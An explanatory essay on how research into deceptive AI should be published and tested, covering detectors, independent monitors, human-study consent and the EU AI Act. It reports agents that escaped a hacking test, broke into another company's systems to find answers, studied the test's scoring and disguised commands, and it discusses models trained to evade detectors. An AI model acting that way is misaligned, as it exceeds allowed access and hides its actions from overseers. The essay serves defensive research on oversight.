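Experiments have shown that deception can arise from ordinary rewards, that understanding beliefs helps a model deceive, and that training a model against a detector can teach it to evade detection. No study appears to have measured how much published research helps real deceivers, or how many people it protects from deception. The case for or against the research as a whole therefore rests on judgement, but some ways of doing it are clearly safer than others.

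### What to publish

Information about how a deception works helps its targets, so researchers who find that shopping assistants mislead customers in a particular way should generally say so. But a company that uses honeypots is deceiving attackers, and a detailed description of its decoys would help attackers avoid them. Information about how a detector works also helps deceivers.

AI systems may also read and exploit such details. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. According to Hochberg, the agents read the test's published paper and code to work out how it would score them. They also wrongly expected the scorer to check their records, and disguised some commands in about 7% of the records investigators examined. Hochberg recommends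 reporting such incidents to an independent body, but leaving out details that could help a model evade monitors.

Cundy and Gleave expect developers to use lie detectors in training because it saves money, and they think it is better to discuss risky training methods openly than inside one or a few large companies. They published their findings, dataset and code. Their openness is compatible with Hochberg's advice, because developers can learn when this kind of training fails without seeing the details of a detector that somebody relies on.

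Withholding a model trained to deceive offers only limited protection if the method is published. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on invented scenarios using a freely available model, so a competent team could reproduce it from the paper. Withholding it mainly stops people who lack the skill or equipment to reproduce it, though that group may include many fraudsters.

Computer security researchers have a useful compromise. They report a flaw privately to the affected company and publish it once there is a fix. This would work well for a finding that a particular assistant deceives its users, but less well for findings about human weaknesses, which may never have a fix. Researchers could instead publish those findings with a tested warning tool, which Masters and colleagues have not yet built.

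### Testing a defence without making things worse

A defence that works against the deceiver it trained with may have learned only that deceiver's habits. Researchers should therefore test it against deceivers kept out of training, preferably ones that another team built. At least one should be designed to account for how the defence works, because a deceiver that accounted for the aleph mechanism could stay within the mechanism's limits until the end of the game.

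Xiao and colleagues avoided harming anyone by using no real users or private information, but they did not show whether their double agents could fool a person. Testing this raises a further problem, because participants must give consent without being told everything. Researchers could tell participants that some of the advisers in a study may mislead them, limit what participants can lose, and explain the deception afterwards.

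Warning a study's participants about manipulative advisers will make them more suspicious than usual. Suppose an adviser's behaviour is six times as likely from a manipulative adviser as from an honest one. A person who starts with a 0.01 probability of manipulation should raise it to about 0.06, but a participant who has been told that half of the advisers are manipulative should raise it from 0.5 to 0.86. The study would therefore probably underestimate how well the deception works in daily life, and could make a defence look more effective than it is.

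Developers should also keep at least one detector entirely separate from training. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. In the example above, suppose one task in ten is impossible, the agent secretly cheats on all of those, and the independent monitor catches 70% of hidden cheating. The training monitor would then flag 2% of all tasks and the independent one 7%. If the agent had stopped cheating, both figures would be zero.

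Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement because both may miss the same cheating. Hochberg cites research in which models trained against one detector also evaded some others. The independent monitor should therefore look at a different kind of evidence, such as what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Developers must also avoid using this monitor to choose which version of a model to release, since repeatedly choosing the version with the fewest flags would also favour concealment.

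OpenAI already follows part of this advice. According to Hochberg, when its monitors for misaligned behaviour flag an example, the company leaves that example's reward unchanged to avoid teaching the model to hide such behaviour. Training may therefore keep reinforcing the flagged behaviour unless the company also removes whatever caused it to be rewarded.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban covers only techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems and would not change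 the wording of this ban.

The Act's ban would almost certainly not apply to a research agent in Avalon or Rescue the General. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. The ban also protects people, and the agents in these experiments deceived only other programs. Even a commercial game with a bluffing opponent should be allowed, because losing a round of Avalon does not cause the significant harm that the ban requires.

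The exemption would not protect someone who turned the same method into a product. A shopping assistant that misled people into ruinous purchases could break the ban, even if it was first trained on a game. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tried a manipulative assistant on customers could not rely on it.

It is harder to tell whether the ban applies to deception that emerges from an ordinary reward. The word "purposefully" seems to fit BBM, whose designers chose to reward false beliefs, better than D-BOS, whose designers did not reward deception directly. But the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if that was not the objective, so a developer could not safely rely on never having asked for deception. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national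 security purposes, which excludes some of the most likely users of such methods.

Company rules focus on much larger dangers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers with such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and deals with it mainly through rules on how customers may use its products.

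These frameworks apply only to the companies' own models, so they would not cover a university's D-BOS agent. Even if they did, the agent would fall far below Google DeepMind's threshold because it can act only inside its game.
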